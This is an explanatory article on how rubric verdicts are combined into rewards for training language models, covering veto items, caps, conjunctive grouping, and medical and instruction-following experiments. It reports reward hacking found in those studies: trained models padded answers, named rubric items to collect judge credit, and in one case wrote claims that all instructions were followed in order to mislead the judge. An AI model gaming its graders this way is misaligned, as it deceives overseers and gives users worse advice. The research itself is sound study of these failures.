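# Veto Items and Hard Gates in Rubric Rewards for Language Models

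## How a rubric becomes a reward, and what a gate changes

A rubric is a list of written requirements for marking an answer, like the sheet a teacher uses to grade essays. Developers of large language models use rubrics to evaluate a model's answers and to train the model to give better ones. In training, a second language model checks each answer against the rubric, a formula combines the verdicts into one number (the reward), and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-reward answers more likely.

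The usual formula adds up points, so an answer can fail one requirement and make up the loss on others. That is reasonable for most requirements but not for a few. For example, an answer that recommends a drug the patient must not take is bad even if the rest is clear and complete. Some designs therefore add a gate, which is any rule that uses the verdict on one requirement to decide whether, or how much, the others count.

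Rubrics entered training because many tasks have no automatic check. Software can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run a program against its tests, but there is no similar check for medical advice or an essay. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, describes how the prompts for grading models gradually grew more detailed until they became checklists, often with a separate one for every question.

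### From verdicts to an update

A rubric item, which many papers call a "criterion", is one written requirement or one fault to avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the training loop that much later work builds on. Before training, a strong language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 items for each prompt, and labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, the model being trained samples 16 answers, called rollouts, to each prompt. A language model called the judge then decides whether each rollout satisfies each item, and a formula combines the verdicts.

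The standard formula is the weighted sum. Write $v_k = 1$ if the answer satisfies item $k$ and $v_k = 0$ if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the weight of that item. For a rubric of $K$ items,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the division makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so every weight stays positive. Other designs give faults negative weights and clip the total to between 0 and 1. Alternatively, the judge can read the whole rubric and return one overall score, which leaves the trade-offs between items to the judge instead of fixing them beforehand.

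One number per answer is not yet a training signal, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), solves this by comparing each rollout with the others for the same prompt. If $G$ rollouts receive the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the group-relative advantage of rollout $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

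The group mean replaces the separate network that older algorithms train to predict the expected reward. *COPO* (2025) explains that the update makes answers scoring above the mean more likely and answers scoring below it less likely. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage, so the model gets no direct information about whether it lost reward for a missed warning or a clumsy sentence.

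Under this formula, adding the same constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the advantages. A gate can therefore influence training only through the reward differences it creates or removes between rollouts in the same group. If it removes all of them, every advantage is zero, a case that *RePO* (2025) lists among GRPO's limitations.

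### Compensation

Suppose someone asks a model about chest pain that spreads to the left arm. The rubric has four items, which require the answer to tell the person to call emergency services (weight 4), explain the likely causes (weight 3), ask about current medication (weight 2) and use plain language (weight 1). The first item is critical. Answer A tells the person to call emergency services but meets none of the other items. Answer B meets the other three but never tells the person to call emergency services.

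The weighted sum gives A 4/10, or 0.4, and B 6/10, or 0.6. If these two answers make up the group, training pushes the model towards B.

Compensation means making up for a failed item by satisfying others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a model that misses the decisive point and can "buy the points back" with advice nobody asked for. The paper argues from the model's incentives. If the model satisfies item $k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected reward is $\sum w_k p_k / \sum w_k$, so raising $p_k$ increases the expected reward in proportion to $w_k$, however hard the item is to satisfy. Recognizing an emergency takes clinical reasoning that the model may not reliably have, while adding a reminder to drink water is easy. If the two items have equal weight, the reward does not favour the harder one. This argument about the objective does not prove that any particular training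 run will go this way, though experiments with a medical model support it.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) takes the distinction between compensatory and non-compensatory methods from multi-criteria decision theory. Compensatory methods let strength on one criterion offset weakness on another, while non-compensatory methods let a poor result on a critical criterion limit the overall score. Most rubrics contain items of both kinds, so few designs abandon the weighted sum altogether. A good explanation, for example, can make up for a missing optional detail.

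Raising the critical item's weight from 4 to 7 corrects the order, giving A 7/13 (about 0.54) and B 6/13 (about 0.46). The weight has to exceed 6, the combined weight of the other items, which is harder to do when a rubric has many items. Gunjal and colleagues give essential items a weight of 1.0 and important items 0.7, so two important items already outweigh an essential one.

Nominal weights can also mislead when the judge returns graded scores instead of yes or no. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an item's real influence is its weight multiplied by its "reward gain", the gap between the judge's average score for answers that satisfy the item and for answers that do not. If the judge gives middling scores on the emergency item, so that its gap is only half as wide as for the other items, a weight of 7 acts like 3.5, and B is ahead again.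 The paper treats weighting and aggregation as separate choices. A gate is part of aggregation because it changes how verdicts combine, whatever the weights.

### The forms of gate

Two more answers, C and D, both fail the critical item and help show how the gates differ. C satisfies only the item of weight 3 and D only the item of weight 1, so their weighted sums are 0.3 and 0.1.

**Binary product.** The simplest gate multiplies the weighted sum by the verdicts on the critical items. If $V$ is the set of those items,

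$$r = S \cdot \prod_{k \in V} v_k$$

One failure makes the product zero. A hard gate like this either keeps the reward it applies to or sets it to zero, and a veto item is one that can zero the whole reward. *CARE* (2026) uses a veto reward of this form, and Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, describe the same mechanism as a hard constraint that cancels the rewards from all other dimensions. *GAPS* (2025), a medical benchmark, uses a similar rule in evaluation, where a contraindicated drug or a wrong dose sets the score to zero, while lesser errors only lose points. In the example, A keeps 0.4 while B, C and D all fall to 0, so the reward no longer shows that B was the most informative of those three.

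Designs differ on whether a veto item also earns points. It does in the formula above, which is why A has 0.4. *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation* (2026) uses one safety item only as a gate, and the reward for a safe answer is the share of ten other items that it satisfies. A would then receive 0, the same as B, because it is safe but satisfies none of the other items. That design also subtracts a penalty of up to 0.2 for overlong reasoning after applying the gate, so two unsafe answers can still receive different rewards, but only because of the length of their reasoning.

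Vetoes also differ in how much of the score they affect. *OG-Rank* (2025) scores an answer on five separate rubrics, including safety and format, each on a scale from −3 to 3. Failing a veto check sets only that rubric's score to −3. The other four still add their points, so high scores on them can compensate for the failure.

**Cap.** A cap limits the reward of a failing answer without erasing it:

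$$r = \begin{cases} S & \text{if the answer satisfies the critical item} \\ \min(S, \kappa) & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

With a cap $\kappa$ of 0.2, A keeps its 0.4, B and C both drop to 0.2, and D stays at 0.1. Failing answers that scored below the cap keep their order, but those that scored above it are now tied. To guarantee that every passing answer beats every failing one, the cap must be below the critical item's share of the total weight, which is 0.4 here. A cap of 0.5 would leave B ahead of A.

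A rubric can set a different score cap for each type of error. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with images and text, limits the score for a reasoning step to 3 if the model picks the wrong governing equation and to 2 if the units do not match. When both errors occur, the lower cap applies.

**Conjunctive group.** Here no single item is critical. Items form groups, and a group earns its combined weight $W_g$ only if the answer satisfies every item in it:

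$$r = \frac{\sum_g W_g \prod_{k \in g} v_k}{\sum_g W_g}$$

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses this rule and adds a failure clause to each group, a sentence naming a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. Items in the same group can no longer compensate for one another, but one group can still compensate for another. If the items of weight 4 and 3 form one group and those of weight 2 and 1 form another, A completes neither group and receives 0, while B completes the second and receives 0.3. B now loses seven points out of ten instead of four for missing the ambulance, yet it still beats A. A conjunctive group increases the penalty for a critical failure without giving the critical item priority. It also withholds credit from an answer that gets the critical item right but misses another item in the group.

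**All-or-nothing reward.** Placing all items in a single group gives

$$r = \prod_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

which is 1 for an answer that satisfies everything and 0 for any other. (At the opposite extreme, groups of one item each give back the weighted sum.) *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) applies the same standard in evaluation, where a model passes a task only by satisfying every item of an expert's rubric. All four example answers receive 0. Nothing can compensate for anything, and the reward also stops distinguishing a near miss from a complete failure.

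**Soft product.** A soft gate scales the reward by a number between 0 and 1. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) scores safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$ separately, each from 0 to 1, and combines them as

$$r = h \cdot s$$

In the example, let $s$ be the graded score for the emergency advice and $h$ the weighted share of the other three items. A has full marks for safety and none for helpfulness, so its reward, the product $sh$, is 0. If the judge gives B, C and D a safety score of 0, they also receive 0. If each instead hints vaguely at seeing a doctor and scores 0.3 for safety, their rewards become 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which ranks the failing answers again. B is now ahead of A because a product is 0 when either factor is 0. If the gate multiplied the whole weighted sum, including the critical item, A would keep 0.4 and B would have about 0.22.

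A variant in *What Broke & Why* (2026) rewards correctness directly and applies the soft gate only to the extras. With correctness $f$ between 0 and 1, the reward is $f + f\sigma(f) \cdot x$, where $x$ is the total points for things such as grounding the answer in sources, minus penalties, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The factor multiplying $x$ is 0 for a wrong answer, about 0.31 for a half-right answer and about 0.73 for a fully correct one.

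**Lexicographic ordering.** A lexicographic ordering compares answers one rubric item at a time, in order of priority, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter. The first item on which two answers differ determines which ranks higher. *EvoIdeator* (2026) uses such a reward to put scientific rigour strictly ahead of secondary aims such as innovation and length. In the example, the order is A, B, C, D. Answers that satisfy the critical item always rank above those that fail it, and the failing answers are still ranked against each other.

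GRPO needs numbers, so a designer has to convert the order into a reward. With yes-or-no verdicts, weights that double at each step will do:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 2^{K-k} v_k}{2^K - 1}$$

Item 1 has the highest priority here, and each weight exceeds the sum of those below it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) argues that vetoes and lexicographic priorities need a different specification from additive weights. This is right for graded scores, because the smallest difference on the first item would have to outweigh any difference on the rest. With binary verdicts, it is right only about vetoes. Large weights can reproduce a lexicographic order, but no positive weights can give B, C and D the same reward.

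### What happens to the answers that fail

The table lists the rewards. The soft product uses an assumed safety score of 0.3 for B, C and D, and the lexicographic row uses the doubling weights.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Order among B, C and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B, C, D |
| Critical weight raised to 7 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.08 | B, C, D |
| Veto | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tied |
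| Cap of 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | B and C tied, then D |
| Conjunctive groups (4 with 3, 2 with 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | B, then C and D tied |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all tied |
| Soft product | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | B, C, D |
| Lexicographic | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.07 | B, C, D |

*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) says that a reward for GRPO should vary whenever answers differ in quality and should preserve partial credit. A veto loses both properties among the answers that fail it, and an all-or-nothing reward loses them among all imperfect answers.

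A reward that preserves the order can still reinforce a failing answer. If the four answers form one group and the critical item has weight 7, A has an advantage of about +1.15 and B about +0.73. B ranks below A but still beats the group mean, so the update makes an answer without the ambulance more likely. The lexicographic reward has the same effect. Under the veto, A rises to +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. A failing answer can never beat the mean there, since zero is the lowest reward available. But B and D are pushed down equally, although B satisfies three items and D only one. The cap also gives all three failing answers negative advantages, but it penalizes D more, with −0.23 for B and C and −1.15 for D.

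## A medical model trained on a weighted sum, and grouping items so that all must hold

The chest-pain example shows that a weighted sum can rank a dangerous answer first. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses medical questions to test whether a model trained on such a sum drifts towards dangerous answers. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, for 300 steps of GRPO with a plain weighted sum as the reward. They then trained again with the same questions and optimizer but changed how the items combine. Their method, ProRubric, uses the conjunctive groups and failure clauses introduced above.

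The medical rubrics came from a public dataset built for about 110,000 questions and presented in *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Language models wrote the rubric items. Medical questions have more than 30 items on average, so a single item rarely carries much of the total weight.

### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

The study scores every medical model twice on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. One score, rubric coverage, uses the items written for each conversation. These items resemble the training items, so coverage is close to what training optimizes. Papers also usually report this score. For example, Li and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter model beats GPT-5 on HealthBench by 69.3 to 67.2.

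Appropriateness is the score on 34 separate items that physicians agreed on and that training never used. These items measure whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly instead of making it hard to find in the text.

Training with the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, most of the drop came within the first 50 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

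Answers also grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician items for the case. One of those items requires that the emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, so the result depends partly on its judgement. It reaches an F1 score (a measure of agreement, with 1 as the maximum) of 0.62 against physicians' labels, while the average physician reaches 0.65. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a disagreement rate among physicians of 22.5% across the 34 items and 25.8% on emergency referrals. A drop of 28 points is far too large for such disagreement to explain, but a difference of one or two points between methods means little.

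The size of the drop varies widely between judges. With Doubao-lite as judge, which is from the same family as the training judge, the loss is only 8.2 points and the coverage gain is 17.7. Doubao-lite passed the untrained model's answer on 27.5% of the physician items where DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it, measured as a share of all physician items. After training, that share was between 44% and 46%, apparently because the model had partly learned to satisfy one family of judges.

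The direction of the change is more certain. GPT-5.6-luna, from a third model family, scored the untrained model at 33.7 and the trained one at 14.4. The researchers also showed pairs of answers to two judges without a rubric. Among the pairs in which each judge picked a winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer 65.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6-luna did so 93.6% of the time.

### Editing answers before any training

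If the weighted sum is the cause, the incentive should be visible in the reward before training starts. The researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them to imitate what trained models do, and measured the change in reward on a 100-point scale. A paraphrase that kept the meaning added 1.1 points, which roughly indicates the noise.

Naming a concrete item from the rubric, without analysing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the general topic lowered it by 0.4, so the answer had to contain something the judge could recognize as the item. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3, because no item forbade such tests. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. If these effects simply add up, an answer that drops the key advice and names one extra item scores about six points higher than the original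 answer.

Adding correct and relevant material that no item asked for raised the medical reward by 22.7 points, three times as much as merely naming an item. The weighted sum therefore favours longer answers generally, including those whose extra content is sound. This fits the trained model's behaviour better than an explanation based on cheating alone. The key decision may still be in the answer, but the user has to find it.

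### How ProRubric groups the items

ProRubric rewrites each rubric once, before training, in three steps.

1. A language model sorts the items into two to five groups that follow the phases of the task. In clinical triage, these are ruling out emergencies, planning the examination and tests, and deciding where the patient should go next. Every item belongs to exactly one group. An item with a negative weight becomes a behaviour that must not occur.
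2. The same model rewrites each group as a short paragraph about what a good answer achieves. The paragraph ends with the group's failure clause, for example that the answer delays urgent care.
3. Each group receives the sum of the absolute weights of its items.

A script checks that no item is missing or duplicated, but not whether the new paragraphs are medically correct. During training, the judge reads the paragraphs and gives one yes-or-no verdict per group. The requirement that every item in a group hold appears only in the text the judge reads, and no program multiplies item verdicts together.

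Grouping items this way demands a lot of the judge, which must check every required part of a group, and a ProRubric group may contain ten. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge wrongly gave credit for an item. In 36.0% of them, the item had several required parts and the judge accepted an answer with only some of them.

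One training question shows the method at work. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the original rubric has 32 items with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

| Group | Weight | Conditions that fail it include |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognition | 59 | no urgent medical evaluation; no advice to avoid food and drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | only harmless explanations; a definite diagnosis |
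| Expected examination and tests | 36 | no CT imaging of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | unexplained jargon; no closing summary of the safety message |

An answer that never recommends urgent care loses the first group's 59 points but can still earn the other 174 of 233, a reward of 0.75, which is well short of a veto. An answer that sends the user straight to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink loses the same 59 points, although its mistake is much smaller.

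With grouping, meeting a single item raises the expected reward only in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds. The edit test confirms this for padding. When the researchers grouped the original items without rewriting them, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 instead of +7.3. Under ProRubric the change was +2.2, with an interval that just includes zero, and an unnecessary test lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

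Deleting the key advice, however, lowered the score by only 2.2 points under ProRubric and 0.8 with the verbatim groups. One likely reason is that an answer that already fails a group can't lose any more points there. So the edit test is good evidence that grouping discourages padding, but rather weak evidence that it protects the most important advice.

### Which part of the change matters

ProRubric raised appropriateness from the weighted sum's 26.0 to 36.8, and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. On the larger model, appropriateness rose from 29.5 to 45.8. The table compares the variants trained on the 4B model. Each result for a trained model is the mean of three runs, and the number after the ± sign is the standard deviation of appropriateness.

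| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 ± 2.2 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 ± 2.7 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit per group | 36.3 ± 1.8 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with one single group | 36.9 ± 1.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
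| Original items, grouped verbatim | 34.9 ± 3.6 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original items, one holistic score | 36.7 ± 0.1 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, items reweighted | 25.3 ± 1.5 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 ± 1.8 | 30.4 | 6,800 |

The weighted sum and the verbatim groups use identically worded items, so comparing them most cleanly isolates the effect of grouping. Grouping alone adds 8.9 points, about a third of what the weighted sum lost. This is good evidence that the way items are aggregated matters, apart from how they are worded.

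It is much weaker evidence for hard gates. In the partial-credit variant, the judge gives each group a score from 0 to 3, so an answer can miss part of a group and still earn some credit. That variant scores 36.3, half a point behind ProRubric. In the holistic variant, which has no gate, the judge reads the original list and gives the whole answer a score from 1 to 10, as in one of the designs that Gunjal and colleagues tested. It scores 36.7, and on the 8B model it scores 47.6 to ProRubric's 45.8. The researchers therefore do not claim that hard conjunction beats partial credit. None of the successful variants scores each item separately and adds up the results.

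The failure clauses account for 2.3 points. That is within the spread between runs, though ProRubric is ahead on all three seeds. The test probably understates the clauses' effect, because it removed only sentences that matched explicit failure phrases and left in other wording with the same meaning.

The single group is close to an all-or-nothing reward, which the next section covers for instruction following. It matches ProRubric on appropriateness but scores 1.5 points lower on coverage. Between 63% and 66% of its rollout groups gave no reward gradient because every rollout in the group received the same reward. It is a little surprising that the model learned as much as it did from the remaining third.

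Moderate reweighting made no difference. The researchers tripled the weight of critical items (13.5% of the total), set the weight of formatting items and duplicates to zero, and gave items that call for needless tests a weight of −1. If the original weights were roughly equal, the critical items together would still carry only about 38% of the positive weight. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about the effect of a critical weight large enough to exceed all the others combined.

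#### Length and other suspects

Long answers may inflate scores, and some evaluations now correct for length. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) subtracts 2.94 points from a HealthBench Professional score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, an 11,700-character answer would lose more than 28 points.

Halving the response limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness almost unchanged, at 27.1. When the researchers had both models answer again with at most 2,048 tokens, a blind judge preferred ProRubric to the weighted sum in 83% of the decided medical pairs. Length alone therefore does not explain the gap between the two rewards. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control does not rule out harm from length.

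Another remedy is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its original behaviour. With a coefficient of 0.01, the weighted sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness, while ProRubric reached 48.0, with a coverage of 30.5 and answers of 4,900 characters. With a coefficient of 0.04, both methods stayed close to the untrained model and learned little, and ProRubric's lead was 4.3 points, just short of the 5-point test the researchers had set in advance. Grouping with the 0.01 penalty looks like one of the best compromises in the study.

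Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate a fixed set of answers, did better still on the medical measures. The answers were released with RubricHub, and each was the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model scored 66.3 on appropriateness, above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric's HealthBench coverage. Choosing among finished answers by rubric score evidently does far less harm than optimizing that score for hundreds of steps, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the released answers came from other models and reflected their style. Fine-tuning also lowered scores elsewhere. For example, the 8B model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

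No version of ProRubric without a KL penalty came near the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the requirements. They also attribute the remaining gap to the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. Judges without a rubric disagree about whether ProRubric improves on the untrained model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

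### Are the rubrics missing something instead?

Mahmoud and colleagues had observed the same reversal earlier in 2026 and explained it differently. They attribute it to under-specified rubrics, which list what an answer should contain but leave out most of the ways it can go wrong.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with RubricHub rubrics and a fairly accurate judge. Three leading models then compared the trained and untrained versions. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

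Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 12,956 rubric items by what they check. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, held 90.2% of the weight. Items that require the absence of errors or unwanted content held 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers call this evidence correlational. They trained each configuration once and suggest reweighting the items and adding negative ones as next experiments.

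Under-specification cannot be the whole explanation, because the verbatim groups improve the result without adding a word to any item. But they leave about two thirds of the loss unexplained, and another experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* supports Mahmoud and colleagues. This experiment added one fixed item to every rubric, for whether the answer addresses the question, stays within its scope and suits the person asking. With the ordinary weighted sum, the added item raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as verbatim grouping did, and coverage did not fall.

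The new item carried between a sixth and a third of the enlarged rubric's total weight. It asks for almost the same thing as the physician items, so the researchers do not count it as part of ProRubric. The judge applied it crudely, and its main effect was to limit length. The failure rate for the untrained model's answers rose from 54.0% to 81.7% when the researchers added more rubric terms, but only to 57.1% when they deleted the key sentence.

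Even so, a missing requirement evidently matters about as much as the aggregation rule. Adding the missing item to ProRubric gave 43.1, which is 17.1 points above the plain weighted sum. Made separately, the two changes gave gains of 8.2 and 10.8 points, or 19.0 in total, so they seem to address largely different problems. ProRubric itself mixes the two remedies, since a failure clause can include a fault that the original items didn't cover. The holistic score may also mix them, if the judge marks down faults that are not on the list.

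*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports improving the items, and does so by repairing rubrics before training. One language model writes a poor answer that passes every item, a second confirms that the answer is defective, and a third revises the rubric to catch the defect. The reward is still simply the share of items satisfied. Across three small models, including Qwen3-4B, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics.

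The gains are sometimes small. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, Qwen3-4B's length-adjusted win rate was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with unrepaired ones. Yang and colleagues' results show that better items help a weighted sum. But they did not train on medical consultations or compare their rubrics with a gate, so the results don't show how much high scores on some items can still offset failures on others.

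### Science, dialogue and writing

The collapse is worse in some domains than in others. The researchers trained separate models for three other domains and judged all four models on general questions, such as whether the answer deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The first two columns of figures show how edits changed the weighted-sum reward before training, and the last two show how appropriateness changed during training.

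| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested material | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The harm is greatest in medicine, where naming an item raises the reward most. Dialogue shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, and there both verbatim grouping and the holistic score perform nearly as well as ProRubric.

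Science is different because an item there may ask for the derivation of a threshold energy, which a model cannot satisfy by mentioning it, and 195 of 300 naming edits left the reward unchanged. Appropriateness fell anyway, because adding correct material still raised the reward. Verbatim grouping and the holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points in any run, while ProRubric recovered 7.5 on average. Rewriting the items individually did not help much either. In science, then, the benefit came from grouping and rewriting together, and the claim that aggregation alone drives the collapse holds only partly. The science rubrics, which came from Gunjal and colleagues, average 7.5 items, some with negative weights, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32. With only four domains, the researchers could not separate the effect of the task from the effect of the rubric's structure.

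It is also debatable whether the science model got worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the model trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90% of the pairs it decided. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed completeness and focus differently. On writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model by a wide margin. The researchers are not sure why, but suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending it.

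Averaged over seven benchmarks in the four domains, ProRubric beat the weighted sum by 46.9 to 45.6 on the 4B model and by 52.2 to 50.4 on the 8B model. It scored lower than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, which asks for surveys of scientific literature, by 61.1 to 62.9 on the 4B model and 64.9 to 65.8 on the 8B model. The ProRubric models tended to summarize the main research methods and sometimes left out niche ones that the weighted-sum models listed. Readers of a literature survey often want the longer list, and an extra method deserves credit even if another is missing.

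## Instruction following with a reward only for meeting every item

Instructions are often less forgiving than a request for a literature survey, because a program that reads only one file format can't use an answer in another, however good its content. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a model with an all-or-nothing reward. In its experiments, this reward works better than two that give partial credit. Later experiments mostly find a much smaller difference, and some find the reverse.

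### The benchmark and the training method

AdvancedIF is a Meta benchmark of 1,645 conversations. Human experts wrote the prompts and the rubrics, and kept only prompts on which a model had failed. In one example, a user wants five to eight hikes in the Ozarks, ordered from shortest to longest, each under a bold, italic, underlined header.

The benchmark has three categories. In 402 conversations, the user gives at least six instructions in a single message, and the rubrics average 7.4 items. Another 736 conversations test whether the model still follows instructions from earlier in the conversation, with an average of 6.1 items. The remaining 507 test instructions in the system prompt, where a developer sets rules for the whole conversation, with an average of 9.8 items. The judge is o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. An answer counts as a success only if it passes every item, which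 is the same rule the reward uses.

The training method, RIFL (Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning), uses training prompts written by people and rubrics written by a fine-tuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model. On held-out prompts, the fine-tuned model's rubric items match the experts' items with an F1 score of 0.79, compared with 0.64 before fine-tuning.

The judge, which the paper calls a verifier, is a second fine-tuned copy of Maverick. It first learns to imitate experts' verdicts and justifications on about 5,000 prompts. It then goes through reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more, where its reward is the share of its verdicts that match the experts'. Its F1 score against human labels rises from 0.515 to 0.656 after the first stage and to 0.728 after the second, close to o3-mini's 0.723.

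In early experiments, the model learned to add claims such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. The researchers then added two items to every rubric. One requires the answer to be free of odd artifacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires its last sentence to be complete. Both work as veto items because the reward depends on meeting every item. The researchers report that this solved the problem, but they support the claim with examples, not a count. In one example, a model trained without the two items wrote jokes for a kindergarten class, explained how each joke met the requirements, and then revised and repeated the whole set.

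### Three rewards on one benchmark

RIFL raised Maverick's AdvancedIF score from 51.4 to 58.1. The score on MultiChallenge, another test of long conversations, rose from 37.4 to 40.3. The score on IFEval, an easier test that software can check, barely changed (89.9 to 90.0).

The researchers then tried two other rewards. One is the fraction of items satisfied, and the other, half-and-half, is the average of that fraction and the all-or-nothing reward. These are the published scores:

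| Reward | Single message | Earlier instructions | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| Fraction satisfied | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Half-and-half | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

The averages rise with strictness, but some of the individual scores look misprinted. The three half-and-half scores average 52.8, not 55.7. If 52.8 is correct, half-and-half did worst of the three rewards. It is more likely that the first score is wrong, since 64.3 there would give the published average and fit the other rows better. The first two scores for the fraction reward also look swapped. As printed, that reward lowered the model's score by 11 points on single messages and raised it by 13 on earlier instructions. Swapping the two scores back would not change the average of 53.6.

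The paper doesn't report error bars or the number of training runs. The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of up to about 1.8 points from the limited number of prompts alone. The 4.5-point gap between the strict reward and the fraction is more than twice that, so the choice of test prompts probably doesn't explain it. The 2.4-point gap between the strict reward and half-and-half could easily be chance. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, which can't be estimated from this table.

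### Strictness, or a reward that matches the test

He and colleagues suggest that the strict reward makes the model try to satisfy the whole rubric instead of a subset. The reward does create that incentive. In an eight-item rubric, meeting the eighth item after the other seven adds only 0.125 to the fraction of items met but raises the all-or-nothing reward from 0 to 1.

A toy experiment in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows how partial credit can leave the last requirement unmet. A small trainable policy assembles a program that should return "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The tests are the numbers from 1 to 60, and only 33 is a multiple of both. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained on the fraction of tests passed had an average pass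 rate of 98%, but only a 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. The all-or-nothing reward still did worse. Policies trained on it did not reach a 90% chance of a fully correct program in any of five runs, while those trained on the fraction reward did so in one.

The researchers at Meta also suspect that judge errors on single items make the fraction of items met a noisier reward. This explanation is less convincing, because the strict reward uses the same verdicts and one wrong "no" removes the whole reward.

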